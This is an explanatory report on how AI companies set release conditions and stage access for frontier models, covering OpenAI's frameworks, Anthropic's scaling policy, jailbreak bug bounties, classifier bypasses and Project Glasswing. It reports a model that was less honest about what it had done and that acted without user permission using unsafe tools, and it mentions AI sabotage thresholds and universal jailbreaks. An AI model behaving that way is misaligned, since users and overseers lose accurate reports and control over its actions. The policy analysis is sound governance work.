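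These losses are as irreversible as the harm from a dangerous release. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows more warming in the meantime.

Most of the patients who die during the wait are not among the people the tests protect. If a company releases a dangerous model, the victims may know whom to blame, but nobody can say which patients an earlier release would have saved. A company worried about its reputation may therefore wait too long, while one worried about its market share may release too soon.

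### What OpenAI learned from two postponements

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss in mid-July 2025. Shortly before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and he set no new date (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, said OpenAI could not retire the model after releasing it. The company had also announced a delay the month before, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were leading in open models (Phillips, *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*).

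OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, along with *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), a study of what an attacker could do with them. The company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to creating biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the level of danger that the company classes as "High" in either field. Tests of the ordinary model alone could not have shown this. It is unclear how much of the work took place after the postponement. The results didn't stop the release, but the tests were worth running if a worse result would have stopped it.

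In September 2026, test results led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. This is a counterexample to Qi's assumption that a more developed model is a safer one.

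The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a cancellation. "Withheld" is more accurate, because Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead and mentioned no later date or condition for releasing this one. The tests could still help OpenAI, since they identified two faults to look for in the next model.

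## On what conditions should release follow?

In a conditional release, a company names in advance the result that will lead it to release the model, so its staff know what to work on. OpenAI named no such result when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What a condition needs

To be usable, a release condition needs a trigger, a test, a judge and a fallback. The trigger is the finding that makes the condition apply, such as evidence that a model can break into a company network on its own. The test is the standard the safeguards must then meet. The judge is whoever decides whether they meet it, and the fallback is what the company will do if they don't.

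For example, a company might promise that if its model completes a simulated network attack, it will release the model to the public only after outside testers have spent 2,000 hours testing its safeguards without finding a general way around them. A panel from outside the product team would judge the results. Until the model passed, only vetted security firms could use it, and the company would review that arrangement every three months.

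If nobody sets a trigger for stricter safeguards, staff don't know when to apply them and may learn of the danger only after launch. But a trigger can leave out the danger that matters most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. None concerns cyber attacks. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws, so that decision didn't follow from any of the thresholds.

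If a company promises to release a model "when it is safe" but names no test, no result can show that it broke the promise. The test also needs a limit on retries. In the worked example with the flawed test, a dangerous model had a 30% chance of passing, and testing first was worth 50.4 when the chance of danger was 10%. Suppose the company can retest a failed model twice after changes that fix nothing, and the tests err independently. The chance that a dangerous model passes at least once rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the value of testing first falls to about 25.

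If the company names no judge, the people running the launch will probably decide, and they have the most to gain from a pass.

If a model fails the test, a company without a fallback must either wait indefinitely or relax the condition. The right fallback depends on how often the test fails safe models. In the worked example it never does, so a model that fails is certainly dangerous. Even the limited variant would be worth 85 − 200 = −115, so the company should withhold the model. But if the test also failed 20% of safe models, a model that failed would have only a 28% chance of being dangerous (0.07 ÷ 0.25). The limited variant would be worth 85 − 0.28 × 200 = 29, making it a better fallback than withholding.

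### What the frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The table compares both documents with the EU code of practice.

| Framework | Trigger | Required safeguards | Who decides | Responses besides deploying or withholding |
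|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model crosses one of four capability thresholds | These vary by threshold. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, they include misuse classifiers, paid attempts to break the safeguards, and protection of the weights | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Exempting trusted users from some classifiers; delaying development or deployment |
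| OpenAI | A model reaches a high or critical level in a tracked field, such as biology and chemistry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | OpenAI, with advice from its safety advisers | Releasing with safeguards; adjusting the requirements after a rival's release |
| EU code | A model reaches a risk tier that the company has defined | Whatever makes the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | The company, which gives its reasons to the EU's AI Office | Restricting use, staging access, withdrawing or recalling the model |

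Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated-research threshold, its standard for the industry is a strong argument that the model won't make anyone, including thieves and malicious employees, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to this standard. Its own plan is to do security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and publish reports. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument.

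The policy requires Anthropic to delay models past that threshold in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show this, Anthropic must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither rule applies if one careless rival is close behind, and chief executive Dario Amodei has said that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

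Even a numerical trigger can be hard to define. Anthropic will treat the automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

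Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, AI could do much of the research without crossing the threshold. If progress without AI's help slowed to threefold a year and AI raised it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress make ninefold (3² = 9). But the overall pace would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that progress in such a case may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

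OpenAI's test for release is vaguer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A safeguard that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both count as sufficient.

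### Do the frameworks only answer whether to deploy?

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) claim that these company frameworks, along with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, address whether to deploy a model at all, but not how to release one that passes yet could still be useful to attackers. They want companies to decide how long defenders should have such a model before everyone else gets it.

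The claim is too strong. Landolt and colleagues themselves describe all three frameworks as setting thresholds at which a company must either add safeguards or withhold the model, and adding safeguards is a decision about how to release it. Anthropic has also set different requirements for different users since October 2024. Under that year's rules, a model for general access had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. Landolt and colleagues are more accurate elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the frameworks "largely focus" on whether to deploy.

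They are right about timing, at least for Anthropic, whose policy doesn't specify how long trusted users should have a model before the public does, or what they should have achieved by then. However, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in its own research to improve the abilities of later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that this is a trial of a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, that Amodei proposes for the industry.

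The EU code, as published by the European Commission, names more of the intermediate options. Under Measure 4.2, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must keep the model off the market, "restrict the making available on the market" through licences or usage limits, or "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary". It must also add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. Measure 5.1 lists "staging the access to the model" as one possible safeguard. A company could limit its API to vetted users, expand access as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the model parameters from public download. The code doesn't specify which of these measures suits which risk, or how long each stage should last.

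To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines its own risk tiers. These must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one must be higher than any tier the model has reached. The company must also add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Suppose a tier begins when a model helps 20% of novices complete a dangerous task, and the company measures 15%. If its tests typically reveal only two-thirds of a model's effect, the true figure could be 22.5%, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The code doesn't set the size of the margin.

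The company both writes the criteria and judges whether it has met them. But it must explain its decision to the AI Office, including whether outsiders influenced the decision, and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has grounds to reverse the release. For example, if it relied on classifiers to block requests for help with cyber attacks, it should reconsider the release if someone finds a reliable way around them.

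### Anthropic's condition for Mythos-level models

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later said it had hoped at the time to offer all its users the same level of capability eventually, provided it had new safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On 9 June it judged that it had such safeguards and released Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers send risky requests to a weaker model.

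Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on tests of offensive hacking with the classifiers on, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. An outside partner found that the model refused every harmful one-message request about cyber attacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks for bypassing safeguards. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But the UK's AISI made progress towards one during brief initial testing.

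The bug bounty result is weaker evidence than it may seem. If skilled testers found a universal jailbreak once every 333 hours on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. The bounty therefore rules out only rates higher than one per 333 hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten equally skilled attackers working full time, a total of 400 hours a week, would find one in less than a week on average. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts all the testing before launch at thousands of hours. If 3,000 hours of equally skilled work produced nothing, the upper limit on the rate would fall to one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. However, AISI's partial success suggests that some testers were better than others, or at least closer to succeeding.

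The condition, as Anthropic restated it in June, was too vague for any test result to show that it hadn't been met. It didn't specify who should test the safeguards, for how long, or what share of attacks the safeguards had to stop, and Anthropic itself decided whether the condition was met. The fallback was better, because defenders could use Mythos Preview while the public waited.

In the June announcement, Anthropic also described a more modest aim than preventing misuse. It wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it wanted to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before people used them at scale. That may be a sensible standard, but someone who read "reliably prevent misuse" more strictly could have decided to wait based on the same evidence, including AISI's progress.

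Three days after the launch, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

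If Anthropic was right about the government's reasons, officials treated one working bypass as a failure, while Anthropic was looking for a universal one. The two sides could have agreed on a test before the launch. For example, Anthropic could have promised to wait until AISI had spent four weeks attacking the final safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On the June evidence, it would not yet have met that condition. Waiting would have delayed the model's benefits, but customers lost access for 19 days anyway.

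Anthropic has written more precise goals for other safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reported reaching it in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties on biological weapons that ran from April to September. Anthropic still judged its own work, including which set of findings was more "substantial", but outsiders knew the deadline and the comparison in advance.

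### Do conditions soften under pressure?

A company can rewrite a condition when keeping it becomes burdensome, and critics of voluntary commitments expect companies to do so. OpenAI had said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

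The first change may be smaller than it looks. If "high" describes a model before OpenAI adds safeguards, a high-risk model with good safeguards may be no more dangerous than one OpenAI rated "medium" after adding them. The exception for critical risk more clearly loosens the rules, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model less capable of harm.

Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was a stronger promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew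 the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Anthropic has made many smaller revisions too. The table draws on the policy's changelog and on Anthropic (2026), the company's page of updates.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest interval between full evaluations rises from three months to six | Looser |
| October 2024 | Testers give informal estimates of a model's distance from a dangerous threshold, instead of showing a sixfold buffer | Looser |
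| May 2025 | Security for the weights no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, receive fully unredacted risk reports | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a published risk report | Stricter |

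This doesn't prove that commercial pressure caused the changes. Anthropic lengthened the evaluation interval after finishing one set of tests three days late, and said the shorter cycle had led to rushed work. Its reason for excluding insiders was that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a more likely way for many people to misuse one. Still, the looser rules in the table mostly reduce what Anthropic must test or protect, while the stricter ones concern reviews and disclosure. A company that kept making such trades could end up with weak release conditions, even if it disclosed them fully.

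Investors don't always punish caution, however. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its November 2026 training delay, although investors were also hearing rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the decision has a date but again depends on the company's own judgement.

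### Can outsiders hold a company to its conditions?

One reply to the critics is that published criteria and outside auditors make it harder to weaken a condition. Publication does make changes easier to see, and critics can document Anthropic's revisions largely because the company keeps a changelog. But Anthropic is allowed to publish a change as late as the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Requiring, say, 90 days' notice before loosening any condition would prevent the company from dropping a condition in the week it fails the test.

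Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have real independence, since they can't have a financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. But the policy guarantees a full outside review only if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it up to a week after that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

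The policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models' marginal risk is low.

Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. Anthropic found specific lists of safeguards "overly rigid", and argues that tests chosen in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". A company can avoid much of this problem by stating in advance who will attack the safeguards, how many hours they will have and what counts as a failure, while letting the testers use whatever methods are current at the time.

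A law, unlike a voluntary policy, can also bind careless competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and with outside evaluators working inside companies. This fits Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause, since a company has less to lose by waiting if its competitors must wait too.

Legal requirements may already be widening the range of risks that companies' frameworks cover. When OpenAI loosened its framework in 2025, it removed the risks of political manipulation and addressed them instead through its terms of service and monitoring after release. A year later, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California law and the EU code and includes a section on harmful manipulation.

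## Who should get access first, and how?

While a company works to meet the conditions for a general release, it can let a few people use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If it does, it has to decide who the first users will be, what they may do with the model, and how long everyone else must wait.

### What a host can and cannot control

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an AI model as both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the file that holds the weights, and they can run it on the right computer. A company that publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool. If it hosts the model instead, it lets people use the tool in limited ways without giving them enough information to build their own version.

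Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text unless they found replacement code online, and then they got the offensive answers too.

In Shevlane's definition, structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as refusal training, and others into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that doesn't want its model used to diagnose patients can turn away customers who plan to do that, without removing the model's medical knowledge. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these limits by altering the model or building a copy.

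OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 show how this works with a hosted model. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It could enforce the rules by monitoring requests, and could later block customers or change the rules.

But customers can still distil a copy from a hosted model's answers, and request limits only slow them down. If a copier needs ten million answers and each account may make 10,000 requests a day, one account would take 1,000 days, but 100 accounts would take ten. The limit works only if the company also checks who is opening accounts. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may also be able to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to a closed model, but also note that the company can detect such an attack and revoke access.

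Monitoring can't reliably show what a customer intends. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief. Closing an account comes too late if an attacker has already received working code that exploits a flaw.

Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page about its current model for vetted users. Some banks and hospitals may not accept that. Anthropic plans to offer them automated monitoring of data that stays on their own systems.

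### From bigger models to wider circles

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions it had trained. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or produce abusive posts. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" only in May, when it revised its position on withholding the larger versions.

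*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between the steps of GPT-2's release. It published sample text from all four versions so others could build detectors. It also let four academic partners study the model early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University, for example, studied how susceptible people are to generated disinformation. OpenAI staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical skill. OpenAI could not rule out misuse by governments, which are harder to observe.

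When OpenAI published the third version in August, it wrote that misuse of that version or findings from a partner could change its plan to publish the largest one. A staged release is worth the extra time only if the company is prepared to change its plan in response to such evidence.

By November, holding back the largest version offered very little protection, because students at Brown University had published a similar model and other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI followed its staged release plan and published the largest version that month, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to study.

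The lack of misuse was also weak evidence about what would happen at the next step, since a small model may write too badly to help a propagandist. Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control because small versions are worse at everything, harmful or not. Shevlane also does not count GPT-2 as structured access, partly because nothing stopped people from modifying the published models.

Once companies began to host their best models and keep the weights private, "staged release" took on a looser meaning: the company usually lets more people use the same model, or lets existing users do more with it, at each stage. The older meaning is still used, so anyone who reads the term in a safety policy should check what changes between stages.

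| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What grows at each step | The model: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters | The group of users: about 50 organisations, about 150 more, then applicants who pass vetting |
| Who can use the model at each step | Anyone | Only the people Anthropic has admitted, apart from public versions with extra safeguards |
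| Whether the company can reverse a step | No, because people have downloaded the weights | Yes, by closing accounts |
| What the company can learn | How the public, including criminals, uses a weaker model | What the full model can do for cooperative users |

Neither kind of staged release shows what criminals would do with the full model, so a company should still have outsiders try to break its safeguards before releasing the model to the public.

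### What researchers and testers need

Some people need early access to a model to study it rather than to use it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers need and how much of it they get.

| Research area | Papers | Developer's internal access | Open-source model | API only | Mixed |
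|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary API was enough for some researchers who measured a model's behaviour, but none of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on one alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and interpretability researchers often need to see and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. The sample began with papers from five AI companies and research groups, so it probably overstates how many researchers have internal access. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that their access often determined which projects they could do.

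Open models could not always fill the gap, because some abilities appeared only in the largest models. Missing information also caused errors. One researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming its developer had trained it with human feedback, but learned after publication that the developer had not.

Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that would let trusted researchers fine-tune a model, see the probabilities behind its answers, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using an old version after the company has replaced it.

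Testers who check a model before release face the same limits and a deadline. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers usually get black-box access, which lets them ask questions and read the answers but not see inside the model. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

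Deeper access can reveal dangers that prompting alone would miss. A model may fail a hazardous task because it lacks the ability or because its training makes it refuse, and a version without refusal training helps testers tell the difference. Fine-tuning shows what an attacker could turn the model into. White-box access lets testers change the model's internal state directly, which sometimes brings out abilities that no prompt revealed.

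Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update. They recommend white-box access and full information when a model's abilities have improved sharply or when the release decision depends on the results. By that standard, a company that makes release conditional on an outside test should give the testers its deepest access. It should also give them enough time, because testers with only a few days can't make much use of extra documents.

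Each additional form of access creates some risk. A tester can use answer probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and a malicious tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. The Google-supported study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks, including stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Companies can reduce these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and tests on their own premises.

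Government testers have often had no legal right to access a model. CAISI, the US testing centre, has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so regular government testing is feasible, but developers can set the terms of a test when they are free to refuse it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic itself, three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chip makers (NVIDIA and Broadcom), Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's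 *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

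People fixed flaws much more slowly than the model found them. Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

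Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* criticises the company for withholding details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic addressed this kind of concern in its update, saying that if it described flaws before users had installed the fixes, attackers could exploit them. That is a good reason to keep the flaws secret for a while, but it means outsiders cannot check the totals.

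They could check more by the time the project was almost five months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its 26,153 findings to maintainers. The ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

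Garrity writes for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The ledger figures also appear to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source code, so they would leave out many fixes that partners made to their own products. Still, when Anthropic finds a flaw, no one is protected until someone fixes it, and another person with a similar model may find it too.

### Who was left out?

Large technology companies could make good use of a head start because they control their own code and employ people to fix it. Many small projects did not get one. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool cURL, was not part of Project Glasswing. According to the company Liverton Security, he complained that many projects at the foundations of the internet were missing from the first group. IntentMesh, an opinion site, argues that people got access by working for an organisation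 that Anthropic could vet and fund. The Linux Foundation was itself a launch partner, yet its *Introducing Project Glasswing* warns against concentrating such tools among "the few with the cash and the headcount".

Access could reasonably start with the software that the most people depend on, but an organisation's size is a poor guide to how many people depend on its software. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source security library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a convincing fake bank website.

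Projects outside the group can still benefit from the model's findings. Garrity recounts that Mythos produced five findings for cURL, and Stenberg confirmed one as a vulnerability. But a maintainer who only receives reports can't choose which code the model analyzes, or use it to write and test a fix.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had not covered well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

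A company can't invite that many users one by one. Anthropic has since moved towards letting users apply for trusted access. As of November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply through verification programmes to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit some work in cyber security and biology.

The company still decides who qualifies. Shevlane accepts that structured access can concentrate power in developers' hands, but argues that publishing a model distributes only some of that power. Each user can then use the model as they like, but nobody gains a say over how others use it. Shevlane would let governments or independent bodies set standards for access.

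*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose the early users. This would also help auditors who fear that a company will cut off their access if they publish unflattering results. Toh and Jain want regulators to set the rules. Under their proposal, teaching models would have open weights, research models would face stricter checks as their capability increases, and the most capable models would require vetting.

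### A model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues try to calculate how long defenders should have access to a model before everyone else. They describe a game in which a laboratory chooses a release plan, and then a defender and an attacker compete over the same software flaws.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work out the flaw from it. Each side takes one action a week, and its AI model determines the chance that the action succeeds.

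The laboratory has three options. A public release gives the new model to both sides at once. A head start gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a chosen number of weeks. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous model. The laboratory wants the highest value of

payoff = defender welfare − *c* × weeks withheld from the attacker,

where *c* is the cost of each week's delay. Welfare is negative because it consists of the damage from attacks plus a small cost for the defender's work. One unit is the damage an attacker does in a week by exploiting one flaw that nobody has patched.

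If an action has a probability κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 31% and of writing an exploit at 26%. An attacker with that model therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for one flaw, leaving out the attacker's shortcut through the patch, gives these averages:

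| Option | Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Head start | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Embargo | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |

A public release saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0. If the defender gets a head start, it ships the patch an average of about 1.5 weeks before the attacker has an exploit, though in many individual cases the attacker will still finish first.

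Landolt and colleagues then solve the full game for two flaws over 48 weeks. After a public release of Mythos Preview, defender welfare is −13.22. If the attacker doesn't get the new model during the 48 weeks, welfare rises by 3.75 to −9.47. A 24-week head start achieves 3.48 of that gain. They subtract an assumed penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 over 24 weeks, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. Another 24 weeks would subtract a further 1.2 and add at most 0.27, so the best head start is 24 weeks, or about 168 days.

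The best length for a head start depends heavily on the number of flaws and the loss from delaying public release. For a single flaw, the typical best head start for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks. If the loss from each week of delay were more than about 0.145, a 24-week head start would be worse than immediate public release, although a shorter head start could still be better than immediate release.

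Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied the success rates, 150 times for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. A head start of some length was the best option in 80% to 95% of these draws, depending on the step. All the draws used a single flaw, so they don't show how reliable the 24-week figure is.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its public version with safeguards, on 9 June. This was nine weeks after it launched Glasswing, well short of 24 weeks. The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most one week before the public release. But Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of the hacking ability that Mythos Preview had, so the defenders' advantage didn't necessarily end on 9 June. Landolt and colleagues' model has no option for a public version with safeguards. In its terms, the head start lasted nine weeks if attackers could easily get round the safeguards, and longer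 if they could not.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that the attacker can't get the new AI model early, but at least one group of outsiders did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced its plan. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had leaked earlier to guess the model's location. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later, which shows that a host can revoke access only after it notices a problem.

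A leak becomes more likely as more organisations get access. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of letting attackers in. The chance of at least one leak is then 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. In the worst case, every attacker would get the model on the first day, and the company would have delayed its release by 24 weeks for nothing. Even if a leak would be that bad, on Landolt and colleagues' figures, planning a 24-week head start is better than a public release unless the chance of such a leak is above about 66%. A few unauthorised users would do much less damage, so leaks are a stronger argument for careful vetting than for giving up on head starts.

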